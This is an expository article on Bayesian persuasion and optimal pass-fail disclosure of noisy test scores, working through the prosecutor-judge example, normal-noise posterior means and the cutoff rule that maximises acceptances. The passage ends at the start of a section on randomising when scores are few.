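# Optimal pass-fail disclosure of a test score

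## A sender, a decision-maker and a rule fixed in advance

Disclosure of a test score is a problem in game theory, specifically the economics of information. One party has a score that measures, with some error, the quality of a person or a product. Another must decide whether to accept that person or product. The party with the score wants acceptance and can disclose the exact figure, nothing, or something coarser such as "pass" or "fail". A school deciding what its transcripts will show employers is in this position.

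In a wide class of cases, reporting only pass or fail can win more acceptances than reporting the score, even from a decision-maker who is fully rational and knows why the other side chose that format. The theory that explains this is called Bayesian persuasion, or information design. Its starting point is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which examines when and how one person can gain by controlling what a rational listener learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Aumann and Maschler's earlier work on repeated games, which used very similar mathematics. A later survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), distinguishes persuasion, which changes only the decision-maker's information, from the two more familiar ways of influencing a decision, which are changing her incentives and making the desired outcome easier to reach.

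### The players and the order of play

The sender chooses the disclosure rule and wants acceptance regardless of the true quality. The receiver is the decision-maker, who sees the report and then accepts or rejects. She wants to accept only when quality is high enough, and she interprets reports by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Before any report, the receiver's expectation of quality is the prior mean (μ). After a report, it is the posterior mean (m). The acceptance threshold (r) is the lowest posterior mean at which she accepts. If μ is at or above r, she accepts without a report, so the sender has no problem to solve. The interesting case is μ below r, where she rejects unless a report raises her expectation to at least r.

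The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines the report for each score, possibly at random. In ordinary speech a signal is a single message, but here it means the whole rule. Full disclosure (reporting the exact score) and no disclosure (reporting nothing) are both signals. The rules between these two extremes involve pooling, which means giving different scores the same report, so that the receiver responds to their average.

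Kamenica sets out the game in six steps. With a test score in place of his more general "state of the world", they run as follows:

1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver observes which signal he chose.
3. Chance determines the true quality and, with some error, the score.
4. The sender issues the report that the signal prescribes for that score.
5. The receiver observes the report but not the score.
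6. The receiver updates her expectation and accepts or rejects.

The model also requires commitment, meaning that the sender cannot change or disobey the signal after seeing the score. He therefore makes his only choice at step 1 and carries it out at step 4.

Two conditions on the list are less restrictive than they look. First, the sender does not need a perfect measure of quality. Kamenica and Gentzkow redefine the unknown as the result of the most informative test the sender can run, so his problem becomes how much of that result to blur. How good the test is still affects what he can achieve. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variance of scores that reflects true quality and not noise. Second, the sender does not always need to choose before he knows any scores. Kamenica points out that a school may know every student's ability when it sets its grading policy. If the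 student body is large, the overall spread of ability is predictable, and the analysis still holds as long as the policy is public. Probabilities then become shares of a population, which are often easier to think about.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a trial rather than a test, but the mechanism is the same and simple enough to check by hand. The sender, a prosecutor, gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits. The judge, who is the receiver, gets 1 for a just verdict (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. If guilt counts as quality 1 and innocence as quality 0, the probability of guilt is the expected quality, so μ = 0.3 and r = 0.5.

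The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, so the investigation is a signal, which he can make precise or sloppy.

An investigation that uncovers nothing leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.3, and she always acquits. If the investigation uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The best investigation for the prosecutor reveals part of the truth and has two possible outcomes, "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant always gets "guilty". An innocent defendant gets "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7.

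Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. The rule labels all 30 guilty defendants "guilty", along with 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 30 people. It labels the remaining 40 "innocent". Half of the 60 defendants labeled "guilty" are guilty, so when the judge hears that label, she assigns a probability of 0.5 to guilt and convicts. When she hears "innocent", she assigns a probability of 0 and acquits. The conviction rate is 60 percent, twice the rate under full disclosure.

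| Investigation | Judge's belief in guilt after the report | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovers nothing | 0.3 in every case | 0% | 70% |
| Uncovers everything | 1 in 30% of cases, 0 in 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0.5 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 60% | 70% |

The last column follows from the same head count. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge correctly acquits 40 defendants and correctly convicts 30, so she is right 70 times in 100, just as often as if she heard nothing and acquitted everyone. The investigation gives her real information but leaves her no better off on average, because the prosecutor has made it only just informative enough for her to convict.

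No investigation can lead the judge to convict in more than 60 percent of cases. The probability she assigns to guilt must average 0.3 across all cases, as explained below, and she convicts only when it is at least 0.5. If she convicts in a share x of cases, those cases contribute at least 0.5x to the average, so 0.5x cannot exceed 0.3 and x cannot exceed 0.6. Reaching 0.6 requires a probability of exactly 0.5 at every conviction and 0 at every acquittal. Full disclosure leads to fewer convictions because it makes the judge certain of guilt whenever she convicts, although a probability of 0.5 would be enough.

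The prosecutor would gain nothing by using more than two reports. Suppose he used ten, and four of them led to conviction. Each of those four leaves the probability of guilt at 0.5 or above. If he replaced them with a single report, the judge's belief after it would be an average of those probabilities, so it would also be at least 0.5 and the judge would still convict. He can merge the six that lead to acquittal in the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whatever a sender can achieve with some signal, he can also achieve with one whose reports are recommended actions that the receiver follows. A sender therefore needs at most two reports when the receiver has two options.

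At a belief of exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the 60 percent figure relies on her convicting anyway. Models usually assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) observe that this assumption is harmless for finding the most a sender can get, but that anyone who uses the model for prediction or design in effect selects the sender's favourite equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by acting differently). The assumption makes little difference in the prosecutor's case. If the judge convicted only at a belief of 0.51 or higher, he could let slightly fewer innocent defendants come out as "guilty" and still obtain convictions in about 58.8 percent of cases.

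### Posterior beliefs average to the prior

Under the best investigation, the judge ends with belief 0 in 40 percent of cases and belief 0.5 in 60 percent, so her average belief is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her starting belief. Under full disclosure the average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, which is also 0.3. Evidence that could raise a rational person's belief must also be able to lower it, and the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her belief on average, and she should already have adjusted it.

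Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posterior beliefs Bayes plausible if their weighted average equals the prior, and they show that some signal can produce any such set. The probability that a given kind of defendant should get a given report is the probability of that kind under the target belief, times the weight on that belief, divided by the prior probability of that kind. For the report "guilty", this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a guilty one. The prosecutor can therefore first pick the beliefs he wants the judge to hold and then design the investigation that leads to them.

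The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, so she is not deceived. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that she will convict 60 percent. When she hears "guilty", she correctly believes that the chance of guilt is one half, since half the defendants with that result are guilty. The prosecutor gains because her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 0.5. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 does him no harm, because she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 turns an acquittal into a conviction. He therefore designs the investigation so that her belief ends up at either 0 or exactly 0.5.

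When quality can take many values and the receiver looks only at its expected value, the posterior means, weighted by how often each occurs, must still average to μ. But this is no longer the only constraint. If a test's most favourable result justifies an expected quality of 70, no way of reporting the results can justify 80.

### From verdicts to scores

The prosecutor's method also works for test scores, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a test has five equally likely results, which justify expected qualities of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and that the receiver accepts candidates with an expected quality of 50 or more. The prior mean is 40, so with no disclosure she rejects everyone. With full disclosure she accepts the candidates at 50 and 60, or 40 percent. Now suppose the sender reports "pass" for 40, 50 and 60 and "fail" for the other two. The average among those who pass is 50,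 so the receiver accepts all of them, and the acceptance rate rises to 60 percent. The candidates at 40 are accepted only because they are grouped with stronger candidates, just as some innocent defendants are convicted because they are grouped with guilty ones.

The cutoff c is the lowest posterior mean that the sender reports as a pass. The sender chooses c, while the receiver's preferences determine the threshold r. In this example c is 40 and r is 50. The cutoff is generally below the threshold, by an amount that depends on how many strong candidates there are to offset the weaker ones. Upper censorship, in which the sender reveals every score below the cutoff and pools the rest, has the same effect as pass-fail. In the example he would report 20 and 30 exactly, and the receiver would still accept 60 percent of candidates, since she rejects those with scores of 20 and 30 either way.

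Unlike the prosecutor, a sender with a score often does not need to randomise. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that if the law forbids the prosecutor to use chance, he does best to disclose fully, and wins a conviction 30 percent of the time. With two kinds of defendant and no randomisation, he can only give both kinds the same report or tell them apart completely. A sender with a finely graded score can instead move the cutoff a little at a time, and Kamenica notes that a sender loses nothing by giving up randomisation when the possible states form a continuum and the actions are few. With only five results, randomising at the cutoff can still help. If the receiver's threshold were 52, the sender would do best to pass the candidates at 50 and 60 and a random half of those at 40, for an acceptance rate of 50 percent.

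### What commitment adds

Once the investigation is over, the prosecutor would like to break his own rule. In 40 cases out of 100 the outcome is "innocent" and he would gain by announcing "guilty". If he were free to, he would do so every time, the judge would expect it, and she would learn nothing from the word "guilty". She would go back to her prior of 0.3 and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Lin confirm that this is the only possible outcome for a prosecutor without commitment whose claims nobody can check. Economists call such communication cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that it can convey some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap, with the sender in effect reporting only the interval in which his observation lies. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course notes, gives a sender who always wants a yes as a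 case where cheap talk conveys no information.

The outcome changes if the sender can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples who may label a box with any true statement or leave it blank. Buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three", so they take a blank label to mean an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that it drives a salesman to disclose everything. A prosecutor in that position would get the full-disclosure result, 30 percent.

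Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, derive these results from one model with two states. Without commitment, the receiver learns nothing from claims she cannot check and everything from facts she can. With full commitment, she learns part of the truth whether or not she can check what the sender tells her. Commitment therefore lets a sender be vague without the receiver assuming the worst, because she knows he chose to be vague before he had anything to hide. Real senders may not be able to commit in this way, but the calculation is still useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game gives the sender more than he gets with commitment. For this prosecutor, 60 percent is therefore the ceiling under any rules of communication.

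## Converting a noisy score into expected quality

The earlier example gave the expected quality for each of its five test results. A real test produces raw scores, and a score of 70 does not mean that the receiver should expect a quality of 70. The sender therefore first works out the expected quality that each score justifies. He can then set the raw scores aside, provided that the receiver values quality in a particular way.

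### Why only the average matters

Suppose an employer gains $2,000 for every point of a worker's quality and pays a wage of $130,000. In thousands of dollars, hiring a worker of quality q gives her 2q − 130, and not hiring gives her nothing. Her payoff from hiring is linear in quality, meaning that each extra point is worth the same to her. So if she is unsure of q, her expected gain is twice the expected quality minus 130, and she hires when expected quality is at least 65.

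One report might show that the worker's quality is exactly 65, while another leaves an even chance of 45 and 85. Under the second, she is equally likely to lose 40 or gain 40, so her expected gain is zero, as it is under the first. She therefore has no reason to treat the reports differently. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same rule to a risk-neutral consumer, who buys a product when its expected value to her is at least that of her outside option. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) calls this the linear case, in which the mean summarises the whole posterior distribution. The linear case also requires the sender's payoff to depend only on the receiver's decision, as it does here.

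The theory below does not cover receivers whose decisions depend on more than expected quality. For example, a hospital might refuse any surgeon with more than a 5 percent chance of being worse than 50. It would reject a candidate who is equally likely to be a 45 or an 85 but accept one who is certain to be a 65, although both have an expected quality of 65.

### Replacing the score by its prediction

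Kamenica and Gentzkow suggested treating the score on the sender's best test as the unknown. With a linear receiver, the sender can also replace each score with the expected quality given that score. The report depends on quality only through the score, so the expected quality after any report is the average of the expected qualities of the scores that lead to it.

We can check this by counting candidates. Suppose 120 candidates have quality 80 and another 120 have quality 40, and a test correctly labels three-quarters of each group as "high" or "low". The high scorers are then 90 strong candidates and 30 weak ones, with an average quality of 70. The low scorers are 30 strong candidates and 90 weak ones, with an average of 50. Now suppose the sender passes all the high scorers and a random third of the low scorers.

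- Counting by score, the passes are 120 candidates at 70 and 40 at 50, which average 65.
- Counting by true quality, they are 100 candidates at 80 and 60 at 40, which also average 65.

For the first calculation, the sender needs only the distribution of the posterior mean under full disclosure, which economists usually label F. Here F puts half the candidates at 50 and half at 70, whereas an error-free test would have put half at 40 and half at 80. Noise affects the sender only by changing F, so it needs no separate theory.

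The reports can be simplified in the same way. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, note that a sender loses nothing by reporting the posterior mean instead of the message that led to it. If "pass" implies an expected quality of 65, he could just as well announce "65". In effect, he chooses how to average the values in F.

### The normal case

The most convenient model has quality following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance A. The score s equals quality plus an error, which is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance B. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of quality q after a score s is proportional to the density of q in the population times the density of the error s − q:

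exp[ −(q − μ)²/2A − (s − q)²/2B ]

Collecting the terms in q² and q gives another normal curve, with its centre at

(μ/A + s/B) / (1/A + 1/B) = (Bμ + As) / (A + B)

This is the posterior mean m, and a rearrangement makes it easier to use:

m = μ + [A/(A + B)] × (s − μ)

Baley and Veldkamp, in *Bayesian learning*, describe the same result as an average of the prior mean and the score, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance).

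Scores have a variance of A + B, of which A comes from quality, so the fraction A/(A + B) is the reliability of the test. To estimate a candidate's quality, the receiver multiplies the difference between the candidate's score and the mean by this fraction, then adds the result to the mean. High scorers are more likely than other candidates to have been lucky, so their quality is on average closer to the mean than their scores are.

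Since m is a constant plus reliability times the score, it also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μ, and its variance is the square of reliability times the variance of scores:

[A/(A + B)]² × (A + B) = A²/(A + B)

That distribution is F. The variance that remains after a score is AB/(A + B), which is the same for every score. The variance of F and this remaining variance add up to the prior variance, A. Liang (2022) points out in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that this is an instance of a general law, which states that the variance of the posterior mean equals the prior variance minus the average variance that remains after the test. A more informative test leaves less uncertainty and so spreads the posterior means more widely.

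### The running example

In the rest of the analysis, quality has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The error also has a standard deviation of 10, so A and B are both 100. The receiver accepts if expected quality is at least 65.

Reliability is 100/200, or 0.5, so a candidate's expected quality lies halfway between the score and the prior mean of 60. Scores have a standard deviation of √200, or 14.14. Across candidates, expected quality has a variance of 100²/200 = 50 and a standard deviation of 7.07.

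| Score | Expected quality | Share of candidates scoring at least this |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 76% |
| 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 70 | 65 | 24% |
| 80 | 70 | 8% |
| 90 | 75 | 2% |

If the sender discloses every score, the receiver accepts candidates who score 70 or more. A score of 70 is 10 points, or 0.707 standard deviations, above the mean, and 24 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. Using F gives the same answer, since 65 is 5 points above the mean and 5/7.07 is also 0.707. A pass-fail rule is better for the sender only if it leads the receiver to accept more than 24 percent of candidates.

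The receiver in the model accepts candidates with a score of 70, where expected quality equals her threshold. If she took scores at face value, she would accept at 65, where expected quality is only 62.5. Accepting at 70 still carries risk. Among candidates with that score, quality has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 7.07, so half of them are below her threshold and about 8 percent are below 55. She accepts this risk because her payoff is linear, so the better candidates in the group make up for the worse ones.

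The candidates she accepts have an average quality of about 69, 4 points more than she requires. A sender who pools scores can use that surplus to get weaker candidates accepted.

Different combinations of quality and noise can produce the same F. A population whose quality has a standard deviation of 7.07, measured without error, would also have posterior means with mean 60 and standard deviation 7.07, so the sender would face the same problem and get the same acceptance rates.

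### When a higher score is better news

In the normal case, the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the score and rises with the score, but neither property holds for every test.

The posterior mean need not lie between the prior mean and the score, even with simple noise. Suppose the average quality is 60 and the error is either +15 or −15, with equal probability. A candidate who scores 70 must have a quality of 55 or 85. If no candidate has a quality of 85, the quality must be 55, which is below average even though the score is above average. Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, show more generally that any combination of prior mean, score and posterior mean is possible if the distributions are unrestricted. They also prove that the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the score when quality and error are independent and both have symmetric, single-peaked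 distributions.

For a sender who wants to set a cutoff, the second property matters more. The standard condition for it is the monotone likelihood ratio property. For any two quality levels, the likelihood ratio of a score is its probability at the higher quality divided by its probability at the lower quality. The condition holds if this ratio never falls as the score rises, and it holds strictly if the ratio always rises. In the running example, the ratio for qualities of 70 and 50 is exp[(s − 60)/5], which is 1 at a score of 60, about 7 at 70 and about 55 at 80.

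Milgrom proved that a higher score is better news for every possible population if and only if the strict version of the property holds. "Better news" means that the whole distribution of quality moves up, and the mean with it. He also showed that the ranking extends to ranges of scores, so "70 or more" is better news than "below 70", and the same is true for any other cutoff. Liang notes that a weaker condition can be enough for a particular population, but a designer who is unsure of the population has good reason to check for the full property.

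When the score is quality plus an independent error, the property holds if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) contains a short proof that posterior quantiles then never fall as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. Liang lists the normal, exponential, uniform and logistic distributions as log-concave, and the Pareto and Cauchy distributions as not log-concave.

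A small example shows what happens without the property. Liang describes a journal editor whose referees grade a paper correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise grade it two grades too high or too low, with equal probability. Suppose a test has similar noise, with errors of 20 points instead of two grades, and 100 candidates take it: 20 of quality 50, 60 of quality 60 and 20 of quality 70.

| Score | Candidates with this score | Expected quality |
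|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 (all of quality 70) | 70 |
| 80 | 6 (all of quality 60) | 60 |
| 70 | 18 (16 of quality 70, 2 of quality 50) | 67.8 |
| 60 | 48 (all of quality 60) | 60 |
| 50 | 18 (16 of quality 50, 2 of quality 70) | 52.2 |
| 40 | 6 (all of quality 60) | 60 |
| 30 | 2 (all of quality 50) | 50 |

Nobody in this population has a quality of 80, so a score of 80 can only come from a candidate of quality 60 whose score was raised by noise. With full disclosure, a receiver whose threshold is 65 accepts candidates who score 70 or 90 and rejects those who score 80. No cutoff in raw scores is equivalent to her cutoff in expected quality.

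A sender who insists on a raw cutoff may therefore get fewer candidates accepted. Suppose the receiver's threshold is an expected quality of 67. Candidates with scores of 70 or more have an average expected quality of 66.2, so she would reject a "pass" that covered all of them. Raising the cutoff to 80 lowers the average to 62.5. Only a cutoff of 90 works, and it passes 2 candidates. If the sender instead passes candidates with scores of 70 and 90, the average is 68 and the receiver accepts all 20.

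Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) show in *A Bias of Screening* that stricter screening can reduce the average value of what gets through. In Liang's version of their example, the average quality of published papers is close to B+ when an editor publishes only the top-rated 5 percent, and A− when the editor publishes the top 13 percent.

The noise in these examples is artificial, but thick-tailed errors can produce the same reversal with a smooth, symmetric distribution. Suppose qualities of 50 and 70 are equally common and the error e has a Cauchy density proportional to 1/[1 + (e/10)²], which makes very large errors far more likely than a normal distribution does. Expected quality peaks at 67.1, at a score of about 74, and falls to 64.4 at a score of 100 and 61.4 at 200. A score of 200 requires a very large error at either quality, so it reveals little about the candidate. A receiver with a threshold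 of 65 would accept scores from about 66 to 94 and reject anything higher.

Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, proves that such reversals are common when the error has a thicker tail than the exponential distribution, and suggests tax declarations as a practical case. In one dataset Heinsalu cites, people in the lowest tenth by declared wealth had more total wealth than those in the second-lowest tenth. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, show that for any population with bounded quality, some well-behaved error distribution makes a lower score better news than a higher one.

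The remedy is to rank scores by the expected quality they imply and to set the cutoff on that scale. Because F is a distribution of expected qualities, it already orders scores this way, and the analysis works whether or not the likelihood ratio condition holds. The condition matters when the sender converts his cutoff into an instruction for the test's markers. It holds in the running example, where an expected quality of m corresponds to a score of 60 + 2(m − 60). The best cutoff there is an expected quality of about 59, so the instruction is to pass everyone who scores 58 or more.

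## Setting the cutoff when the acceptance threshold is known

If the sender knows the receiver's threshold r and the distribution F of expected quality under full disclosure, he can calculate his best signal. He ranks candidates by expected quality and passes them from the top down, as long as the average expected quality of those who pass is at least r. The cutoff c is the expected quality at which he has to stop.

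### When a signal can help

The sender gains nothing from disclosure if the prior mean is at or above r. In the running example the prior mean is 60, so a receiver with a threshold of 58 would accept every candidate without a report. Full disclosure would cut acceptances to 61 percent, because she would learn which candidates fall short of 58. The sender should say nothing or, equivalently, pass everyone. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, prove a similar result for an adviser who meets an investor repeatedly and earns a fee each time she invests. He should stay silent while she is willing to invest, because telling her anything cannot raise today's fee and he can always tell her later.

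At the other extreme, no report can get anyone accepted if every score implies an expected quality below r, since no group of such candidates can average r. This can happen even if some candidates' true quality is well above what their scores imply. In the earlier example, the test labels three-quarters of strong and weak candidates correctly. Half of the candidates have a quality of 80, but the high scorers average only 70, so a receiver with a threshold of 75 accepts nobody, whatever the sender reports.

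A normal distribution has no highest value, so in the running example some score always justifies acceptance, though such scores may be too rare to matter. If the receiver required 85, she would accept about 2 candidates in 10,000 under full disclosure and about 5 under the best pass-fail rule.

A signal helps in the cases between these extremes, where μ is below r and some scores imply an expected quality of r or more. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general version of this condition. The sender gains if there is some finding he would want the receiver to know, and if a slightly worse opinion would not change the decision she makes without a report. Both hold here, because she rejects everyone without a report but would accept candidates with high enough scores. Full disclosure wins acceptance for the candidates at or above r. If some of them are strictly above r, the sender can also pass some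 candidates below r while keeping the average quality of those who pass at r or more.

### Why the best rule is a cutoff

Like the prosecutor, the sender can merge all the reports that lead to acceptance into one "pass" and all the others into one "fail" without changing any decision. He then has to decide only what proportion of the candidates at each level of expected quality will pass. Let f(m) be the share of all candidates whose expected quality is m, and p(m) the proportion of them that he passes. He wants as many passes as possible, so he maximises

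Σ f(m) p(m)

The receiver accepts those who pass only if they average at least r, which means that

Σ f(m) p(m) (m − r) ≥ 0

The second sum is the slack in the passing group, the quality it has beyond what the receiver requires. For a continuous distribution, integrals replace the sums.

Candidates above r add to both sums. If the sender fails any of them, he can gain by passing them instead, so the best rule passes them all.

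Passing a candidate below r uses r − m of the slack and gives the sender one more acceptance. All acceptances are worth the same to him, so the best candidates to add are those just below r, who use the least slack. Suppose that r is 65 and that he passes a candidate at 50 while failing one at 60. Swapping the two keeps the number of passes the same and frees 10 units of slack, which is enough to pass two more candidates at 60, who use 5 each. The same kind of swap improves any rule that passes one candidate while failing a better one. The best rule therefore passes everyone above some cutoff and fails everyone below it.

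It remains to say where the cutoff goes. If the passing group averages more than r, some slack is left over and the sender can lower the cutoff a little further. He stops when the slack runs out, at the c that solves

E[m | m ≥ c] = r

The left side is the average expected quality of all candidates at c or above. When F is continuous, the equation has one solution, because this average rises continuously with c, from μ when everyone passes towards the top of the distribution. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022, *Censorship as optimal persuasion*) give the rate of increase as (a − c) × f(c) / [1 − F(c)], where a is the average among those who pass, f(c) is the density of candidates at the cutoff and 1 − F(c) is the share who pass. The factor a − c appears because raising the cutoff removes the weakest members of the group, who are that far below its average. Because the average rises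 with c, a sender without a formula for F can find c by trial, lowering it when the average is above r and raising it when the average is below. If he has records of past candidates, he can sort them by expected quality and work down from the top until the running average falls to r.

Kolotilin (2015), in *Experimental design to persuade*, showed that the sender should disclose only whether the receiver's utility is above a cutoff. The model may also include public information, and the precision of both sources matters to the sender and the receiver. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the procedure as a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. They sort the possible states by the receiver's payoff from accepting and add them to the bag, starting with the highest, until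 her expected payoff would turn negative. Renault and colleagues give the same solution, with the last state included only in part, and show that it is unique if no two of the bad states give the receiver the same payoff.

Both papers rank by the receiver's payoff from accepting, so their argument is more general than the rest of the theory. For a linear receiver, this ranking is the same as ranking by expected quality. The hospital that refuses any surgeon with more than a 5 percent chance of being worse than 50 is not a linear receiver. But because the sender knows the hospital's rule exactly, he could still rank surgeons by that chance and pass the safest first, until the average chance among those who pass reached 5 percent.

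The argument also covers only the current decisions. A sender who will face the same receiver again may do better to save his slack, as Renault and colleagues show with an example. An investor thinks conditions have a 2 percent chance of being good and a 98 percent chance of being very bad, and with those two possibilities she invests only if the odds of good conditions are at least even. Her adviser can get her to invest 4 percent of the time today, but the other 96 percent of the time she learns that conditions are certainly very bad and, in this example, never invests again. By tomorrow, however, conditions may well have become only mildly bad, and then a 1 percent chance of good ones is enough for her to invest. If the adviser says nothing today, he can get her to invest about half of the time tomorrow. The example is extreme, and when there are only two possible states, he always does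 best to use the slack at once.

### Evenly spread scores

The cutoff equation is easiest to solve when F is uniform, so that every expected quality between 0 and 1 is equally common. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion*, use this case as a benchmark. The prior mean is 1/2, and r lies between 1/2 and 1. Candidates between c and 1 average (c + 1)/2. Setting this equal to r gives

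c = 2r − 1

The share of candidates who pass is 1 − c, or 2(1 − r). Under full disclosure, the receiver accepts a share of 1 − r, so the pass-fail rule doubles acceptances. If r is 0.7, the cutoff is 0.4, and the receiver accepts 60 percent of candidates, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure.

The factor of two arises because, with evenly spread scores, each candidate above r can offset one who falls short of it by the same amount. In general, the number of candidates the sender adds for each one above r is the average surplus of those above r divided by the average shortfall of those he adds. The sender gains more when the strong candidates are far above r and many others are just below it.

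Dividing the prior mean by the threshold, as in the prosecutor's case, gives a maximum pass rate of 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent, which is too high here. To reach it, the sender would have to leave the receiver certain that everyone who fails has a quality of 0, which is impossible with these scores. The candidates below 0.4 average 0.2. Since passes and fails together must average 0.5, the share who pass is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 60 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that when only the expected state matters, a calculation based on means alone shows whether persuasion can work but may overstate how well.

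### The cutoff in the running example

In the running example, expected quality is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 7.07, and r is 65. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the cutoff exceeds the mean, φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The average above the cutoff is a standard formula, so the equation becomes

60 + 7.07 × φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)] = 65

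The ratio φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] must therefore equal 5/7.07, or 0.707. The ratio is 0.798 at z = 0 and 0.675 at z = −0.2, and trial and error gives z = −0.146. The cutoff is an expected quality of 58.97, which corresponds to a raw score of 57.9.

About 56 percent of candidates pass, compared with the 24 percent the receiver would accept under full disclosure. Those who pass have an average quality of 65, and those who fail average 53.7. The distribution of posterior means, which economists usually label H, is therefore 65 with probability 0.56 and 53.7 with probability 0.44. Its mean is 60 because it must equal the average quality of all candidates.

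Out of 100 candidates, 24 have an expected quality of 65 or more. They average 69.2, so each has about 4.2 points of slack, or 100 points in all. This slack lets the sender also pass the next 32 candidates, who average 61.9 and so fall about 3.1 points short each. Acceptances rise by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 in the uniform case, because the average strong candidate's slack offsets the shortfall of more than one weaker candidate.

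| Lowest raw score that passes | Share who pass | Average quality of those who pass | Share the receiver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24% | 69.2 | 24% |
| 65 | 36% | 67.3 | 36% |
| 60 | 50% | 65.6 | 50% |
| 58 | 56% | 65.02 | 56% |
| 57 | 58% | 64.7 | 0% |
| 50 | 76% | 62.9 | 0% |

The sender gets more acceptances as he lowers the passing score to 58, but none at 57. Babichenko and colleagues show more generally that a receiver who accepts a pass at the best cutoff also accepts it at any higher one. Setting the cutoff slightly too high therefore loses a few acceptances, while setting it slightly too low loses all of them. A passing score of 60 gives up about 6 acceptances per 100 candidates but leaves a margin of 0.6 points, which may be worth having in case the sender has misjudged the average or the threshold.

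The cutoff moves further than the threshold. If the receiver required only 62, the cutoff would fall to 52.8 and the sender could pass 84 percent of candidates, against 39 percent under full disclosure. If she required 70, the cutoff would be 66.1 and the sender could pass 19 percent, against 8 percent under full disclosure.

Upper censorship would do exactly as well as pass-fail disclosure here, as it did in the example with five results. The sender would also have no reason to say more about those who pass, because the receiver already accepts them.

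### What the receiver loses

The receiver gains m − r points of quality from accepting a candidate and nothing from rejecting one. With no disclosure she rejects everyone and gains nothing. Under the best pass-fail rule she accepts 56 candidates in 100, but they average exactly 65, so she again gains nothing. She gains 100 points from accepting the 24 strong candidates and loses 100 points from accepting the 32 weaker ones.

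Full disclosure would let her keep the strong candidates and refuse the others. Its value to her is the average over all candidates of the amount by which m exceeds r, counting zero for those who fall short:

7.07 × φ(0.707) − 5 × [1 − Φ(0.707)] = 2.20 − 1.20 = 1.00

Full disclosure is thus worth about 1 quality point per candidate. The employer gains $2,000 from each point, or about $200,000 for every hundred candidates, but she gets none of this under the pass-fail rule. Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015) show in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that her payoff from any signal lies between the no-disclosure and full-disclosure values. When the sender knows her threshold, his best rule gives her only the no-disclosure value. They ask why she would then employ him at all, and answer that she does better when he is unsure of her threshold.

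The receiver loses only by accepting candidates she would have rejected had she seen their scores. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whenever an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that this action is right. Applied to scores instead of true states, this result means she never rejects a candidate she would have accepted on seeing the score.

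She could recover the whole loss if she could commit to a stricter standard, accepting a pass only if those who pass average at least 69.2. The sender's best reply would be to set the cutoff at 65, and she would accept exactly the candidates she wants. But keeping the commitment goes against her interest once a report arrives. If those who pass average 67, she gains 2 points by accepting, and a sender who expects her to do so will ignore the stricter standard. The sender has the advantage in this model because only he can commit.

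### Randomising when there are few scores

The earlier example with five results showed that a lottery at the cutoff can help when there are few possible scores, because the slack may cover only some of the candidates at the next score.

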